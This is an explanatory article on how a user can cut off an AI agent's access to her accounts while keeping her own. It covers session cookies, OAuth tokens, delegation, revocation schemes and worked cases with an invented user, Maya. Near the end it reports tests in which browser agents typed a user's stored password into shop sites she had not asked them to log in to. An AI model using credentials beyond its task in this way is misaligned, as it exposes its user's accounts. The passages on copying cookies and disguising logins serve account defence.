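# Revoking an AI agent's access without locking out its human user

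## How websites recognise a person and an agent acting for them

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that acts in a person's accounts on their behalf, such as by sorting mail or claiming a refund. To get into an account, the agent needs a credential, which is anything the website or application that holds the account (the service) accepts as proof of who is asking or what they may do. Revoking the agent's access means getting the service to stop accepting that credential.

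People who want to revoke an agent's access usually want to do it quickly and keep using the account. The agent may have started sending messages its owner never asked for, or the company that runs it may have announced a break-in. Locking the whole account would stop the agent, but it would also cut the owner off from her bank alerts and work correspondence, and interrupt any other agents doing useful work there. A more limited measure will work only if the service can tell the agent's requests from the owner's, which depends on what the agent presents when it connects.

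Agents that sign in to websites with their owners' accounts became ordinary during 2026. In September OpenAI launched dots, personal assistants inside ChatGPT that keep working between conversations, for subscribers to its Pro plan. It opened them to the Plus plan on 2 December, as Ortiz reported in *Dots opens up* (2026). OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a dot that notices a recently bought television now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the owner approves. Work like that may well require the owner's account at the shop. Since 2 December a dot can also sign in to websites with saved logins, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). The logins come from ChatGPT's password manager, a connected 1Password vault or the password manager on the owner's phone. The owner approves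 a login once, and the dot then stays signed in until the session expires.

### What happens at login

"Signed in" has a fairly exact technical meaning. A website does not check a password every time someone clicks. It checks once and then relies on something else:

1. The person enters a username and password, and perhaps a code from a phone. The service compares them with its records.
2. If they match, the service opens a session, the period for which it will treat that browser as logged in. It generates a long random string and sends it to the browser.
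3. The browser stores the string, which is the session cookie, and attaches it to each later request to that service.
4. The service looks up the string, finds the session it belongs to, and answers as it would answer the account holder.

In an example from *Cookies*, a revision of the technical specification (Bingler, West and Wilander, 2023), the server sends the browser a name, SID, and a value, 31d4d96e407aad42, and the browser returns both with its next request. The value's sixteen characters encode 64 bits, which allows about 18 billion billion possible values, too many for anyone to guess the right one. *Session Management*, part of the digital identity guidelines of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets 64 bits as the minimum length for a session secret.

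Anyone who copies an ordinary session cookie can act as the person who logged in, because the service checks only for possession of the string. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* points out that the cookie is enough to enter an account without the password or second factor. As partial defences, NIST mentions newer schemes in which the browser must prove cryptographically that it holds the secret instead of sending it, and allows services to monitor sessions for signs of fraud. Neither measure is aimed at an agent that the account's owner has given access.

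The service creates a new secret at each login, so someone who logs in on a laptop and a phone has one password but two sessions, each with its own cookie. An agent "using my login" may therefore be sharing the owner's session, or it may have opened another one with the same password.

Sessions also expire. NIST describes an overall time limit that starts at login and an inactivity limit that restarts whenever there is activity in the session. The inactivity limit is meant to end sessions that people have left unattended. An agent that checks an inbox every few minutes will keep restarting that limit, leaving only the overall limit, which varies by service, to end the session.

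### What a token is

A token here is a credential made for a program. Programs usually get one through OAuth, a standard that lets a person give a program access to an account without giving it the password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) gives the example of a woman who wants a printing service to print photographs she keeps on a photo-sharing site. She logs in at an authorization server, which the photo site trusts, and approves the request. The server then issues the printing service an access token, a string that represents a permission with a particular scope (what the token may be used for) and lifetime. The printing service presents the token to the photo site and collects the pictures. In OAuth, the program that asks for access, in this case the printing service, is called the client.

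Access tokens are usually short-lived, so the authorization server may also issue a refresh token, whose only use is to obtain new access tokens. The owner then does not have to approve everything again an hour later.

| Credential | Who creates it | Where it goes | What it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password | Usually the account holder | To the login page, once per login | Opening new sessions until the password changes |
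| Session cookie | The service, at login | To the service, with every request | Acting as the logged-in person until the session ends |
| Access token | The authorization server, after the owner approves | To the service, with every request | Actions within the token's scope until it expires |
| Refresh token | The authorization server | Back to the authorization server only | Obtaining further access tokens |

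Session cookies and access tokens are both strings that software attaches to a request. A session cookie stands for a person's logged-in browser, while an access token stands for a permission that a person gave to a program. NIST forbids services to treat the token alone as a sign that the person is present. NIST also warns in its guidelines that a token can stay valid long after the person has left and the session has ended, so logging out of a website doesn't guarantee that a program with its own token has stopped.

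### Agents that click and agents that call

Some agents operate web pages much as a person does, by reading the screen, clicking buttons and typing into forms. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes one such agent, whose browser runs on a remote computer and keeps running after the owner closes her laptop. When the browser reaches a login page, it pauses and shows her a form, where she types the password. OpenAI says that the model does not see the password and that ChatGPT does not store it. The signed-in session remains afterwards. OpenAI added the sign-in form on 25 August 2026. Notebookcheck notes that shortly before then, OpenAI's documentation had ruled out signing in to any site.

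Other agents never look at the page. They call an API (application programming interface), a set of commands that a service publishes for other programs. A program can use an API to request today's messages, for example, and receive them as data. ChatGPT's connected apps are built to access outside services such as Google Drive and Slack in this way. According to OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT*, the account owner signs in with the provider, reads a screen listing the requested permissions, and approves them.

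The type of credential usually depends on the interface. Web pages use a cookie, and programming interfaces (APIs) commonly use a token. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops identity standards, therefore warns that agents that control a visual interface bypass the authorization controls that services have built around their APIs. It adds that services often cannot distinguish an agent's actions from the user's own.

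But the pairing is only a convention, and OpenAI's products depart from it in both directions. The iCloud Mail plugin for ChatGPT is a connected app with no web page to click through, yet OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* tells users to set it up with an app-specific password, an extra password that an Apple customer creates for a particular program. Site tools, which are structured commands that a website offers to the agent, run on the user's signed-in session, according to OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*, although one might expect them to use tokens.

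Agents that click also differ in whether they share the owner's sessions. The cloud browser keeps its own cookies and does not touch the sign-ins on the owner's device, so the owner and the agent have separate sessions at a given shop. In October 2026 OpenAI also let people give ChatGPT control of tabs in their own Chrome (Schoon, *ChatGPT gets deeper Google Chrome integration including control over tabs*, 2026). A tab in the owner's Chrome would normally send the cookies that Chrome already holds, so the shop would receive the same credential whether the agent or the owner clicked.

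When revoking an agent's access, it is more useful to know which credential the agent holds, and whether anyone else is using the same one, than whether it is "a browser agent". A single task may involve more than one credential, since ChatGPT can use a connected app, the cloud browser or both, depending on the request.

### Why handing over a password causes trouble

Long before AI agents, people gave their passwords to outside programs, for instance so that a new website could import their contacts. Hardt opens the 2012 standard with a list of what goes wrong when they do:

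- The outside program has to store the password for later use, typically in readable form.
- Services have to go on supporting passwords, with all their known weaknesses.
- The program gets far more access than it needs, and the owner cannot limit it to part of the account or to a period of time.
- The owner cannot cut off one outside program without cutting off all of them, and has to change the password to do it.
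- A break-in at any one of the programs exposes the password and everything behind it.

A service stores one password record for an account. If the owner and two programs all submit the same correct password, the service can't use it to tell them apart, and rejecting it locks out all three. To revoke one program's access, the owner has to change the password and give the new one to any program she wants to keep.

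This complaint is narrower than the one people often make about agents with shared logins, which is that removing the agent locks out its owner. In the 2012 description, the owner gets back in without much trouble because she knows the new password, but her other programs lose access and she has to spend time reconnecting them.

The complaint also concerns stored passwords, but the newest consumer agents no longer work quite that way. If OpenAI's description of its sign-in form is right, the first item on the list does not apply to a login made through that form, and a later break-in would expose a session but not the password. The third item still mostly applies, since a signed-in session generally lets the agent do whatever the owner could do on the site, except actions that require entering the password again. On the fourth item, a changed password takes effect at the login page, which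 an agent with an open session has already passed.

Fourteen years after the OAuth standard appeared, shared credentials remain common, at least in business. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat their agents as independent identities. The rest run them on credentials inherited from human users or on shared API keys (45.6%), which are fixed secret strings that programs present to an interface. The figures don't cover households, which may well differ.

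### Maya and her two agents

In an invented example, Maya has one mail account that two agents use. One sorts her incoming mail: it files newsletters, flags bills and drafts replies. The other books her travel and needs the mailbox because airlines send confirmations there and hotels expect replies from her address. Both jobs are plausible. OpenAI says ChatGPT can already start a task whenever a new Gmail message arrives, and CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists travel arrangements among the tasks OpenAI advertises for its dots.

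Maya finds that the travel agent has accepted a hotel's offer for a trip she is not taking. She wants to remove its access to her mail before it answers anything else. She wants the sorting agent to keep working, because it has a month of filing rules that she does not want to set up again. She also needs to use the account herself, because she is expecting a message from her landlord.

Maya's options depend on how the travel agent got into her account. If she gave both agents her password, all three of them logged in to the mail service with the same details, but each login opened a separate session. If she approved each agent on the mail provider's permission screen, the provider issued each one its own token. If the travel agent works in a tab of the browser she is using, its requests carry the same cookie as hers. She may not know which of these applies, because an assistant that can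 use either a connected app or a browser may have chosen one without asking her.

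## What it takes to cut off one party and not the other

Maya wants to end the travel agent's access to her mail and keep everything else in the account working as before. This requires selective revocation, an action at the service that makes it refuse every request the travel agent makes to the account but still accept every request from Maya and her sorting agent that it would have accepted before. Cancelling everyone's credentials is not selective because it also locks out Maya and the sorting agent. Cancelling only one of the travel agent's two credentials is not enough because the agent can still use the other.

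Few people dispute that a user should be able to end an agent's authority without ending the account. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on property rights and AI agents, takes this position. *VERA* (2026), a design for agents whose work crosses several organisations, also requires a revocation to name the particular delegation to withdraw, rather than a whole credential or everything a party can do. Whether a service can revoke a single delegation depends mostly on its records.

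### Four conditions

Selective revocation requires that:

1. The service keeps a record for the agent that is separate from everyone else's. It may be a session or a grant, which is the recorded permission that one person has given to one client.
2. The service can tell which record each request relies on.
3. The service can cancel that record alone.
4. The agent holds no other credential that works.

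A service cuts off access by changing a record that it checks when a request comes in. If Maya and the agent depend on the same record, any change affects both of them. If they have separate records but their requests look alike, the service has to treat those requests the same way. Even if the service can cancel the agent's record without touching Maya's, this disables only one credential, and the agent keeps its access if it has another.

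Suppose the travel agent works in a tab of Maya's browser. The mail service has one session for both of them, so ending it logs Maya out. She can log in again, but if the agent still controls the tab, it gets the new session too. *Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks* (2026) describes a way to avoid sharing a session. The user asks an authorization server to create a session key for a particular agent and states how far she trusts it. The server gives the key to that agent once and registers the agent as its owner, which creates an entry that can be cancelled later.

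Separate records for each agent are of little use if requests don't identify which record they rely on. Maya's mail provider might list her approvals on a settings page, one line per agent, while its mail servers accept tokens that carry only her name and some permitted actions. If she deletes the travel agent's line, that agent's next request will still look just like one from the sorting agent, so the servers must accept both or refuse both.

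A missing control can cause the same problem. If both agents logged in with Maya's password, the provider has three sessions and may well be able to tell them apart. But if its only control is a "log out everywhere" button, using it to cut off the other agent also logs out the sorting agent.

Finally, suppose that Maya cancels the travel agent's token and the provider immediately stops accepting it. Weeks earlier, she had signed in to her mail through the agent's cloud browser. That session still works, so the agent keeps emailing the hotel. She may not think of the session as something the agent has. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that the agent choosing an action and the software holding the credentials can be separate entities. For Maya's purposes, the agent's credentials include any that its operator keeps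 for it.

Who has access today does not show whether a spare credential or permission exists. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compares two organisations in which the same agents can do the same things. In one, an agent may export data only because another agent passed on the permission. In the other, the exporting agent also has a direct grant from the organisation. When the organisation revokes its grant to the intermediary, the export has to stop in the first case but may continue in the second. The paper proves that with an owner and N agents, at least 2^(N(N−1)/2) arrangements of grants look identical in who can reach whom, yet for any two of them, some later series of revocations would leave different access. That makes 8 arrangements for three agents and about 35 trillion for ten.

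An AI model is no substitute for the provider's list of grants when working out what access remains after a revocation. Choi and colleagues gave four open-weight models pairs of histories that had the same current permissions but opposite correct answers after a revocation. Given short extracts of the histories, the models got both answers right in at most 2 of 16 pairs. When the researchers added a trusted allow-or-deny decision, the models got both right in 15 or 16 pairs.

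### Delegation and impersonation

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, the standard for trading one token for another, describes two ways for program A to act for user B.

Under delegation, A keeps its own identity, and the token typically names both parties, with B as the subject and A as the actor. If A is a travel agent acting for Maya, a mail service can identify both of them from such a token. Under impersonation, A receives B's rights within some defined context and is "indistinguishable from B in that context", so the token names only Maya.

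To refuse the travel agent without also refusing Maya, a service must be able to identify the agent in the request. A delegation token identifies both the agent and Maya, so the service can block the agent alone. An impersonation token identifies only Maya, so a rule against the agent would not match its requests, and a rule against Maya would block them both. Jones and colleagues allow that some parts of the identity system may be aware of the impersonation, but they do not require it.

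An agent that uses Maya's password or session cookie is impersonating her in the same sense, even though no token exchange takes place. Delegation meets only one of the four conditions, so a token that names the travel agent does not help if the provider cannot cancel it or if the agent also has her password.

### A narrow token that names only the user

Jones and colleagues note that a system may limit impersonation in scope or time, or even to a single use. For example, a token that names only Maya could let the travel agent read and answer mail in one folder for ten minutes. This is much safer than giving the agent her password, but it is less clear whether anyone can revoke the token without also cutting off Maya.

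I would separate the name on a token from the identity of the token itself.

A provider that gives every token a serial number can refuse token 4417 and accept the rest, even if they all carry the name "Maya". But without a record that 4417 went to the travel agent, nobody can tell which token to refuse. The authorization server may have this record, because it issued the token. If it does, and the mail service checks tokens with that server, the token meets the conditions even though it is an impersonation token.

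In that case the server can still refuse to issue the next token. The agent then loses access within ten minutes, while Maya and the sorting agent keep theirs. For many purposes that is close enough to selective revocation, but it requires the server to recognise the agent when it asks for a token. Jones and colleagues warn that if a server does not authenticate the programs that request exchanges, anyone with a compromised token can exchange it for others. The agent can also do a lot in ten minutes, since it can answer a hotel in seconds. The narrow scope limits the damage in that time, but it doesn't help anyone tell the agent from Maya.

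### Which kind of revocation Maya wants

Even a service with perfect records has to decide how far a revocation reaches. *Revocations* (Hagström, Jajodia and colleagues, 2001) classifies revocations along three dimensions with two options each, giving eight kinds. It starts from database systems in which people who receive a permission can pass it on.

**Propagation** is whether revoking a party's access also revokes the access it gave to others. Cramer and Casini's *Postulates for Revocation Schemes* contrasts an employee who moves to another post, whose earlier grants should remain, with a user who has abused his rights, whose grants should be revoked. Suppose the travel agent has let a visa-application agent read Maya's mail. A local revocation removes the travel agent but keeps the visa agent, as if Maya had approved it herself. A global revocation also removes the visa agent, unless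 it has permission from someone else.

**Dominance** determines whether a revocation also withdraws other people's grants to the same recipient. Suppose Maya has made her partner Ben a manager of the account, and both have approved the travel agent. A weak revocation withdraws only her approval, so the agent keeps its access through Ben. A strong one also withdraws his, because his authority came from her. Aucher, Barker and colleagues, in *Dynamics in Delegation and Revocation Schemes*, see a use for weak revocation when someone has lost trust in the recipient but still trusts the other grantors to judge for themselves. *VERA* similarly requires that an agent with another valid chain of authority stay active. That rule suits two departments that share an agent when one of them drops out, but it wouldn't help Maya, because Ben's approval would keep the agent active.

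**Resilience** concerns whether a revocation holds against later grants. The service can delete the permission, which someone may then grant again, or add a block that overrides new grants until someone lifts it. In *Resilient Delegation Revocation with Precedence for Predecessors is NP-Complete*, Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues give the example of Alice, who distrusts Bob and blocks him from a file so that nobody she has authorised can let him back in. If Ben reconnects the travel agent next week without knowing about the hotel, only a block will keep the agent out.

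Maya no longer trusts the travel agent, so she wants a strong, global and resilient revocation that leaves the sorting agent alone. The 2001 definitions need some care here, because Cramer and Casini found a fault in the version that deletes permissions instead of blocking them. Maya approved both agents directly, and the travel agent then shared its own permission with the sorting agent. If she now carries out a strong global deletion against the travel agent, the sorting agent loses even the approval she gave it. It would have kept that approval if she had acted before the travel agent shared its permission.

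Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues show that the blocking version could admit someone even when every chain of grants leading to them ran through a person who had blocked them. Under a definition that prevents this, deciding who has access is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast for every large network of grants. The difficulty goes away if the parties form a simple tree, as they do when Maya alone approves her agents and the agents share nothing.

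### Other ways to stop an agent

The *Permission Revoking Event* entry in MITRE D3FEND, a catalogue of defensive security techniques, defines revocation broadly enough to include reconfiguring permissions to prevent specific actions. Maya needs a narrower definition, because several of the controls available to her will stop something but leave different things in place.

| Measure | What it ends | What it leaves |
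|---|---|---|
| Revocation | The service's acceptance of a credential or grant | Completed actions, copied data and any other credentials |
| Expiry | Acceptance, at a time fixed in advance | Access until then, and perhaps a means of renewal |
| Suspension | Acceptance, until someone lifts the block | The permission, ready to restore |
| Narrowing a permission | Some of the permitted actions | The other actions |
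| Cancelling a task | One job | The credential and the agent's other jobs |
| Closing the agent program | The running program | A credential that the service still accepts |
| Blocking traffic | Requests by one route, such as a network address | A credential that works by any other route |

Suspension suits an owner who is unsure what went wrong. *Modelling Delegation and Revocation Schemes in IDP* (Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues, 2014) builds on the 2001 classification with a scheme in which lifting a block restores the earlier permissions, so nobody has to set them up again. Narrowing access could stop the travel agent from sending mail, but the agent could still read the landlord's message. Blocking traffic may cut off the wrong agent, since two agents from the same company may well connect from the same addresses.

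The term "revocation" often covers several measures. *Delegation Rights* calls for revocation to invalidate active credentials, stop pending automated work and, where the law or a contract requires it, trigger the deletion of data. Different companies may be responsible for these steps, and a "remove access" button at the mail provider may only invalidate the credentials.

### Stopping the program instead

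Sometimes Maya can close the travel agent instead of revoking its access. Closing the program stops it from sending requests, rather than changing which requests the mail provider accepts, so the provider doesn't have to cooperate or keep a separate record for the agent.

If an agent works in a tab of its user's own browser, both use the same cookie, and revoking it would lock her out too. She can instead take away the agent's control of the browser and stay logged in. The common claim that an agent sharing a credential can be cut off only by ending the human's own access is therefore too strong.

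Closing the program is enough if it exits and doesn't restart, and if there are no other copies of its credential except any that Maya uses herself. This would work for a small program on her laptop that keeps its token only in memory and has never sent it anywhere. The provider would still accept the token, but nobody would have it after the program exits.

Many agents can keep working after Maya closes her laptop. A cloud browser keeps running, and a task that starts whenever new mail arrives may bring the agent back. The operator may keep the token on its own servers after the agent disappears from Maya's screen. A thief may also have a copy, and Maya cannot check because copying a cookie leaves no mark on the original.

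Whether the user can rely on the agent's stop button depends on why she wants the agent gone. If it misread a hotel's offer, and she trusts the company that runs it to honour the button, pressing it will probably be enough. If the company has just announced a break-in, the intruders may have copied the agent's credential for her mail account. The stop button can't disable those copies, so she needs the mail provider to refuse them.

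## Agents that use a person's own session or password

When an agent gets into an account with the account owner's login, the service has no grant to cancel, only sessions and a password. The owner can usually log out, log out other devices, or change the password. The effect on the agent depends on how it got in. On some sites, logging out signs out the owner but not the agent.

People often say that the only way to cut off an agent like this is to end the owner's own access. Whether that is true for Maya depends on which of these describes her travel agent:

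- It is part of the browser she uses herself.
- It runs in a remote browser that holds a copy of her cookies.
- It runs in a separate browser profile, where she typed in the password herself. A profile is a browser's store of cookies, history and saved logins, and one browser can have several.
- It holds her password and logs in without her.

In every case, her sorting agent has a session that she opened for it and doesn't know the password.

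### What the three controls do

When a user logs out, the browser deletes its cookie and the service should end the session in its own records. If the service doesn't, a copy of the cookie still works. In *Measuring Web Session Security at Scale*, Calzavara, Jonker and colleagues used an automated tool to log in to and out of 6,124 popular sites. On 469 of them, about 8%, the server kept the session open. The researchers used publicly shared logins, which are mostly for low-value accounts, so the figure may not hold for banks or mail providers. Even specialists use "logout" to mean several different things. Jones and Allen (2018) note in *What Does Logout Mean?* that OpenID Connect, a standard for signing in to one site with an account at another, has three separate logout specifications.

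"Log out other devices" normally ends every session except the one in use, but many services don't offer it. *A Transcontinental Analysis of Account Remediation Protocols of Popular Websites* (2023) found that 33% of sampled sites let users sign out of individual sessions and 27% let them sign out everywhere. In *Inconsistent, Incomplete, and Insecure*, Bhattacharya, Daffalla and colleagues opened accounts at 100 popular services and searched each one for records of access. They found lists of sessions at 26 services. At 29, they found no record or notification that would help an owner tell one access from another. The wording of the control also matters. Reddit's forced logout, for example, ends the session in use as well.

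The effect of a password change is the hardest to predict. Krause, Suray and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of the Security, Usability, and Automation Capabilities of Password Update*, changed passwords on 96 sites, using new accounts created between September 2024 and February 2025. Eight sites announced that the change would end all sessions, and twelve announced that it would end some sessions but not the one in use. On 21 sites, the researchers lost their own session without warning. They conclude that most sites leave an intruder logged in after a password change. This may well be right, but they recorded what the sites announced, and some of the others may end old sessions without mentioning it.

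Facebook used to keep a user's other sessions active after a password change unless the user chose to end them, as Ghasemisharif, Ramesh and colleagues (2018) found in *O Single Sign-Off, Where Art Thou?*. Someone who changes a password to get rid of an agent should therefore check the list of sessions afterwards, if the service has one.

These controls may not affect other sites that the agent entered through the account. Ghasemisharif and colleagues simulated an attacker who had broken into a Facebook account and used it to log in to 95 other services. They then tried the remedies open to the victim. Logging out of Facebook left the attacker logged in at services already entered, because each had set its own cookie. At Yelp, changing the Yelp password locked the attacker out, but changing the Facebook password did not. Of the 95 services, 89.5% had no way to end active sessions, and at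 71 the victim had no way to remove the attacker. The figures are eight years old, but if a site sets its own cookie after such a login, that session still has to be ended at the site itself. If the travel agent used Maya's mail account to sign in to a hotel site, she has to deal with the hotel site separately.

### An agent in Maya's own browser

If the travel agent is part of Maya's browser, the mail provider receives her cookie from her own computer whether she or the agent clicked. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* describes an agent that shares its owner's passwords, cookies and stored data as "basically the user". The AI model usually runs on its maker's servers, but the requests to the website still come from the owner's machine. The browser label sent with each request may not identify the agent either. Perplexity's Comet, a browser with a built-in agent, sends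 the same label as Google Chrome, which is one of Amazon's complaints in its lawsuit against Perplexity. Other browsers built on Chrome's code, such as Vivaldi and Brave, often do the same because some sites disable features for browsers they don't recognise.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, measured how much such agents share with the user. In January and February 2026 they tested seven browsers with agents on web pages they had built. One page listed pigs as the animals Alice liked if the browser held a particular cookie, and cows if it didn't. The researchers set the cookie and asked each agent which animals Alice liked. Every agent answered pigs, although ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode did so only when the user had switched it to "logged in". The agents either read the page that was already open or reloaded it with the user's cookies.

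They differed much more in what else they could reach and do:

| Browser and agent | Reads tabs from other sites | Types into a page on request | Reads a password shown as dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | With permission | No | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | No | Yes | Yes, if logged in |
| Chrome with Gemini | With permission | Yes | No |
| Claude for Chrome | With permission | Yes | Yes |
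| Edge with Copilot | Yes | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | No | Yes, except passwords | No |

Roesner and Kohlbrenner recorded a "yes" if an agent did something once. If it didn't, they tried at least three more times in new conversations. They could not always tell whether an agent was unable to do something or its model had refused, so an update or a cleverer prompt could change some of the answers. Firefox's limits are clearer because its agent received only the text of a page that the user had chosen to summarise. It could read Maya's mail if she asked for a summary, but it had no means of answering a hotel.

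The last column matters for revocation because an agent that can read a masked password field may learn the password when Maya logs in, and switching the agent off doesn't make the password secret again. The test shows only that the text could reach the agent, not that any company kept it. Still, if Maya no longer trusts the company that runs the agent, she has a reason to change the password too.

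The common claim is correct for this kind of agent when access is revoked at the service. Logging out stops the agent only until Maya logs in again. Logging out other devices ends the sessions on her phone and in the sorting agent's browser, but leaves open the one the travel agent is using. Changing the password may not end the shared session. If it does, the agent is still in her browser and regains access when Maya logs in again. The provider could restrict what the session may do, but the restriction would apply to Maya too.

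Maya can stop the agent in the browser instead. According to *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025), Chrome's agent lists its steps as it works, and the user can stop the task or take over at any time. To keep the agent from starting again, Maya can turn the feature off or, if the agent is an extension such as Claude for Chrome, remove the extension, and she loses only the agent's help.

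Removing the agent is more dependable than blocking the browser's connection to the company behind it. Blocking the connection would usually work, because the agent needs the model on the company's servers. But as Educated Guesswork points out, a company could put a smaller model on the user's own machine, which would let the agent keep working without the connection.

### A remote browser with copied cookies

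Another way to give an agent access to an account is to copy the owner's cookies into a browser on a remote machine, so that the agent is already logged in. The mail provider then receives the same cookie from two places, Maya's flat and perhaps a data centre. It may notice the second IP address, but both places share one session.

Maya may not be able to see the copy. Ghasemisharif and colleagues copied three cookie values from a test account on Facebook and used them on another device. Facebook sent no alert, and its list of active sessions did not show the second device. Facebook's list may work differently now, but any list with one line per session has no separate line for a second user of the same cookie.

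Cleaning up the computer the cookie was taken from doesn't help either. Notebookcheck describes a victim of cookie theft whose antivirus program removed the malware, but whose account was sending spam two days later because the stolen cookie still worked. Maya could likewise uninstall the program that copied her cookies and still leave the remote agent logged in.

The three controls can do the opposite of what she wants:

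- If she logs out and the provider ends the session on its server, both she and the agent lose access. If the provider only has her browser delete its cookie, as on the 8% of sites that Calzavara and colleagues found, she is out and the agent is still in.
- If she logs out other devices, the provider keeps the session she is using, and the agent holds a copy of that session's cookie. The agent stays and the sorting agent goes.
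- If she changes the password at a provider that spares the session in use, the agent stays for the same reason.

The claim that the agent's access can't end without Maya's is therefore true here if "access" means the session, but Maya can have more than one session. She first uninstalls whatever copied the cookies, so that it can't copy the new session's cookies too. Then she logs in to her mail in a different browser, which starts a session the agent has no cookies for. From there she ends the old session, and the remote agent's copy stops working. She keeps access to her mail throughout, but has to log in once in the new browser and again when she goes back to her usual one. If the provider can't end sessions individually, she can use the new browser to log out all other devices, but she then has to log the sorting agent in again.

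### Sessions that work on one device only

Some services now tie a session to the device where it began, which makes a copied cookie almost worthless. The technique is called Device Bound Session Credentials, and Notebookcheck reports that Chrome now uses it. It works roughly like this:

1. At login the browser creates a pair of cryptographic keys. It gives the public key to the service and keeps the private key on the device, in protected hardware where possible.
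2. The service issues a cookie that lasts only a short time.
3. When the cookie is about to expire, the service sends the browser a challenge. The browser signs it with the private key, the service checks the signature against the public key, and the browser gets a fresh cookie.

Someone who copies the cookie to another machine can use it only until it expires, because that machine doesn't have the private key needed to get the next one. Scott Helme's *Device Bound Session Credentials* presents the technique as a defense against malware that steals cookies after the victim has logged in, when the password and second factor no longer offer protection.

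A remote agent using Maya's copied cookies would lose access in the same way, without anyone having to notice it or revoke anything. Each service has to adopt the technique for its own sessions, so this works only if Maya's mail provider has done so.

Device binding protects Maya against copies of her cookie on other machines, but not against an agent in her own browser. The browser signs the challenge for the whole session, so the provider can tell from the signature which device a request came from, but not whether a person or a program made it. If the agent works in a separate profile on her laptop, that profile has its own session and key, and both work normally.

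### A separate profile where Maya logged in

If Maya opened a separate profile for the travel agent and typed her password into it, the agent has its own session with the service. The service can end that session and leave hers open, and some services let users do this themselves.

Many browser agents work this way. *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues, 2025) examined eight of them. ChatGPT Agent, Google's Project Mariner and Browserbase's Director ran their browsers in the cloud. Browser Use, which can run on the user's own computer, opened the user's installed copy of Chrome with a new profile, without their browsing history or saved passwords. Claude for Chrome ran as an extension in the user's existing browser. The researchers made 15 measurements of each agent and found 30 privacy problems in total, at least two in each. They counted only problems that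 a person would not have had when using the underlying browser directly.

One of the measurements shows whether an agent is likely to stay logged in after a task. The researchers sent each agent to a page that tried to store a cookie and several other kinds of data, then started a new task and sent the agent back to see what remained. Comet, ChatGPT Agent, Project Mariner and Director had all kept something. ChatGPT Agent had kept only cookies, but a cookie is enough to return to an open session. Of the four, only Director's makers neither told users about the stored data nor gave them a way to delete it. A Director user who had logged in to her mail through the agent would have had to end the session at the mail provider or wait for it to expire. These were 2025 versions, and the defaults may have changed.

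If Maya can open the agent's profile, the simplest remedy is to log out from inside it. This ends only the agent's session, provided the server invalidates that session at logout. Deleting the profile also works if no copy of the session cookie exists elsewhere, although the provider may keep the unused session open until it expires.

Otherwise Maya has to find the right line in the provider's list of sessions, which may be difficult. A cloud browser will probably appear with an unfamiliar location, but a profile on her own laptop will probably appear with the same city, operating system and browser as her own session. Bhattacharya and colleagues found that Snapchat marks the session in use, which would at least keep her from ending her own. But many services confuse sessions with devices. X describes sessions as the devices that have used the account, while Google groups sessions by device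 and warns that one device may have several. If both of Maya's agents run on her laptop, their lines may be nearly identical, and she may have to guess which is which from the login times.

Lists of active sessions can also be wrong. In one test, X's list showed three sessions as active when two were open and three had ended. An attacker can also disguise a login deliberately. Bhattacharya and colleagues could disguise the source of a login at 41 of the 61 services that displayed a device or location. Daffalla, Bohuk and colleagues had earlier hidden or disguised logins at all four of the major services they examined in *Account Security Interfaces*. An ordinary AI agent that books travel has no reason to do this, but an intruder who has taken it over might.

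If Maya can't tell the lines apart, she can log out all other devices, which ends the sessions of the travel agent, the sorting agent and her phone. Changing her password does the same at some providers, but at others it doesn't affect the agent. Once its session ends, the agent can't log back in by itself, because Maya typed the password and the agent never had a copy. Browsers often offer to save passwords, so she should check that the profile didn't save hers when she logged in.

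### An agent with a stored password

An agent that holds the password can open a new session whenever it needs one. The provider checks the password, may ask for a second factor, and issues a new cookie. As in the previous case, the agent's session is separate from Maya's and the provider can end it just as easily, but the agent then logs in again.

A second factor may prevent this, depending on where the code is sent. Krause and colleagues changed passwords on 96 sites and met an extra email check when logging in to 19 of them. The travel agent reads Maya's mail, so an emailed code would do little to keep it out of her accounts at other sites.

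To keep the agent out, Maya has to change the password and end the agent's session, preferably in that order. If she ends the session first, the agent may log in again before she reaches the password form, which was two to six steps into the settings on the sites Krause and colleagues studied. If she only changes the password, the agent can't log in again, but it may keep the session it already has.

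Maya also has a reason to hurry, because anyone who knows the current password can usually change it. An intruder who controls the agent could lock her out before she acts. At some sites, an open session may be enough to change the password. On 16 of the 96 sites, the password-change form didn't ask for the current password, although some of these sites may have checked the user's identity in another way.

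Changing the password is important even if the agent has stopped, because the agent may have given it to someone else. Ukani and colleagues gave their agents the username and password that an invented user, Sarah, used for most sites, then asked them to find the cheapest shoes in a shop. One shop page offered a discount to anyone who logged in, and another hid the price until the visitor did. Claude Computer Use and Director, which had Sarah's details from an earlier message, entered her username and password on both pages, although the user had not asked them to log in there. If Maya's travel agent did the same on a hotel site, the site's operator could try the password on her mail account, and ending the agent's session would not prevent that.

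Changing a password may not lock out an agent that can use the person's password manager. Parker explains that Chrome's agent must get the user's confirmation before Chrome signs in with a saved password, and that the model has no direct access to the password. ChatGPT's dots can now use saved logins too. Such an agent can sign in without reading the password, which limits what it can leak. But when Maya changes her mail password, she will naturally save the new one in her password manager, and an agent that still has permission to use that entry can log in with it. She needs to withdraw the permission before she updates the entry.

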